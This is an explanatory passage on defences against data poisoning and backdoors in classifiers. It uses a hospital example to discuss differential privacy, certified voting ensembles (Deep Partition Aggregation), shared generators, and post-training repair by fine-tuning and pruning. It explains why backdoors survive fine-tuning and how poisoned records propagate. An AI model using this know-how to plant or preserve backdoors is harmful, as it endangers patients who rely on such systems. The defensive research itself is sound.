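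More data can reduce the loss of accuracy. Stadler and colleagues trained classifiers to sort hospital patients into five levels of risk of death. With 1,000 records, accuracy was 72.2% after training on real data and 62.0% after training on PrivBayes data at $\varepsilon = 10$. With 5,000 records, it was 74.2% and 68.4%. But $\varepsilon = 10$ guarantees almost no protection against poisoning, because a single record could still multiply the probability of an outcome by 22,000.

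The trade-off has been worse for images. In *GAN-Leaks*, Chen and colleagues could keep generated faces looking good only by adding so little noise that $\varepsilon$ exceeded $10^{10}$, which guarantees nothing. Training took ten times as long, and FID worsened from 14.86 to 15.63. Membership attacks still became less accurate, so a little noise can help in practice even without a useful guarantee. The experiment is old, and larger datasets or newer GANs might tolerate more noise.

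### Voting among separately trained models

Another way to limit a record's influence is to let it affect only one of many classifiers and then have them vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training record to one of $m$ partitions, using only the contents of that record. Adding or removing other records can't change where it goes.
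2. A separate classifier trains on each partition. The random seeds are fixed in advance, so the same records always produce the same classifier.
3. All the classifiers vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

A record that the attacker inserts can corrupt only one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer is safe from

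$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

inserted or deleted records, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 classifiers judge a patient, and 150 vote for "pneumonia" and 90 for "healthy". Up to 30 poisoned records can't change the answer, because even if each switches a vote, the result is a 120–120 tie, which goes to "pneumonia". If ties go to "healthy", the limit is 29. Altering an existing record counts as one deletion and one insertion, possibly in different partitions, so when ties go to "pneumonia", up to 15 altered records can't change the answer.

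This limit, called a certificate, is exact and doesn't depend on what the poison looks like. It covers clean-label attacks, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, assuming the trigger can't fool classifiers trained on clean data. The drawback is that each classifier is trained on very little data. The last column of the table gives the number of records that can be inserted or deleted with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

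| Dataset | Partitions | Average images per partition | Accuracy | Records withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | – |

A model can learn digits from a few dozen examples, so the vote works well on them. On CIFAR-10, more partitions lowered accuracy so much that the certificates shrank too. With 1,000 partitions, fewer than half of the answers were right even without an attack.

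*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, this kind of voting with the most data-efficient classifier is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from classifiers that learn from fewer examples.

### What a shared generator does to the vote

Using a single GAN to supply extra examples for these classifiers, which have too little data, breaks the certificate. If the hospital trained one GAN on all 10,000 of its records, drew 50,000 synthetic patients, and divided them among 250 classifiers, one poisoned source record could change the generator's weights, and through them every synthetic patient in every partition. All 250 votes could then change, so the certificate would not cover even one poisoned source record.

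The vote would still protect against tampering with the synthetic patient records after the generator made them. In the pneumonia example, an attacker would have to insert more than 30 synthetic records to change the answer. The certificate applies only to changes in the data the hospital divides up, so it can't cover anything that happened earlier.

Levine and Feizi encountered a similar limit with a shared feature extractor, a network that learns to represent images without using their labels. They trained one on all the CIFAR-10 images and used it in all 250 classifiers. Accuracy rose from 55.65% to 90.33%, and at least half of the answers could withstand 124 flipped labels. But the certificate covered only flipped labels, because a poisoned image could alter the extractor and therefore every classifier.

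An ensemble can have certified robustness to poisoning even when its classifiers share some training records. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each record train several classifiers but fixes in advance which ones, so the number of votes it can affect is known. A generator trained on the whole dataset has no such limit. Making the generator differentially private would restore some protection, but the guarantee would only be probabilistic, with $k$ poisoned records multiplying the chance of a wrong answer by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

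To recover the exact certificate, the hospital could divide the source records first, then train a separate generator on each partition. A poisoned record would then affect one generator, one classifier and one vote. This follows from the definition of the certificate, though Levine and Feizi's experiments didn't use generators. The hospital would also have to fix the seeds for training and sampling independently of the data.

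The hospital would need 250 generators, each trained on about 40 patients. Its 100 patients with the rare condition could appear in at most 100 partitions, so at least 150 generators would be trained without an example of it, and their classifiers could outvote the rest. Generators trained on so few records would also probably memorise them. The attack in *GAN-Leaks* was nearly perfect against GANs trained on 512 images or fewer, so releasing the samples would expose the patients. The samples also add no information to the records used to train the generators, so a hospital allowed to train classifiers directly on each set of 40 records might do just as well without the generators.

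A solution that needs less compute is to share a generator that the attacker can't influence, such as a DAGAN trained on a separate, trusted collection of images. If the generator stays fixed afterwards, each partition can use it to make variations of its own images. A poisoned image would then produce poisoned variations only within its own partition, so the certificate would still hold. The size of the benefit is unknown, and the certificate would be worthless if the generator contained a backdoor.

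### Repairing a model after training

If the hospital discovers poisoning only after installing the warning system, it may try to repair the system instead of retraining it from scratch. The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of trusted records. This works best when the poison affects ordinary inputs. Suppose poisoned data taught the system that women rarely have a certain illness. Trusted records of women with the illness would then produce large errors, and correcting those errors would move the weights in the right direction.

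A backdoor is harder to remove because trusted records don't contain the trigger. The system already classifies these records correctly, so its loss $L$ on them is close to its minimum. Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Near the minimum, the gradient is almost zero, however badly the system behaves when the trigger is present. Larger steps or longer training may erase the backdoor through catastrophic forgetting, but they can also erase useful skills. A trusted set of 1,000 records contains only about ten patients with a condition that affects 1% of people, so the repaired system may get worse at recognising them.

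Pruning neurons that stay inactive on trusted records fails if the backdoor uses the same neurons as ordinary inputs. It didn't remove the BAAAN backdoor, and it couldn't stop the striped-picture attack without reducing accuracy. Pruning can also harm patients with rare conditions, because a neuron that responds only to such a condition will look unused if the trusted set has no examples of it. Fine-tuning after pruning can recover some lost accuracy, but only for the kinds of patient in the trusted set.

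A hospital without enough trusted records can fine-tune the model on generated images that don't contain the trigger. Whichever method it uses, it is hard to check whether the backdoor is gone. Measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the hospital usually doesn't know, and accuracy on ordinary patients may have looked normal even while the backdoor was present.

Repairing the warning system also leaves the generator and its training files unchanged, so the next round of retraining could reintroduce the poison. If the hospital knows which records or which generator caused the problem, it is safer to discard them, along with every synthetic patient derived from them, and retrain from the last version from before the attack. This takes more work than fine-tuning, but nobody has to find the trigger.
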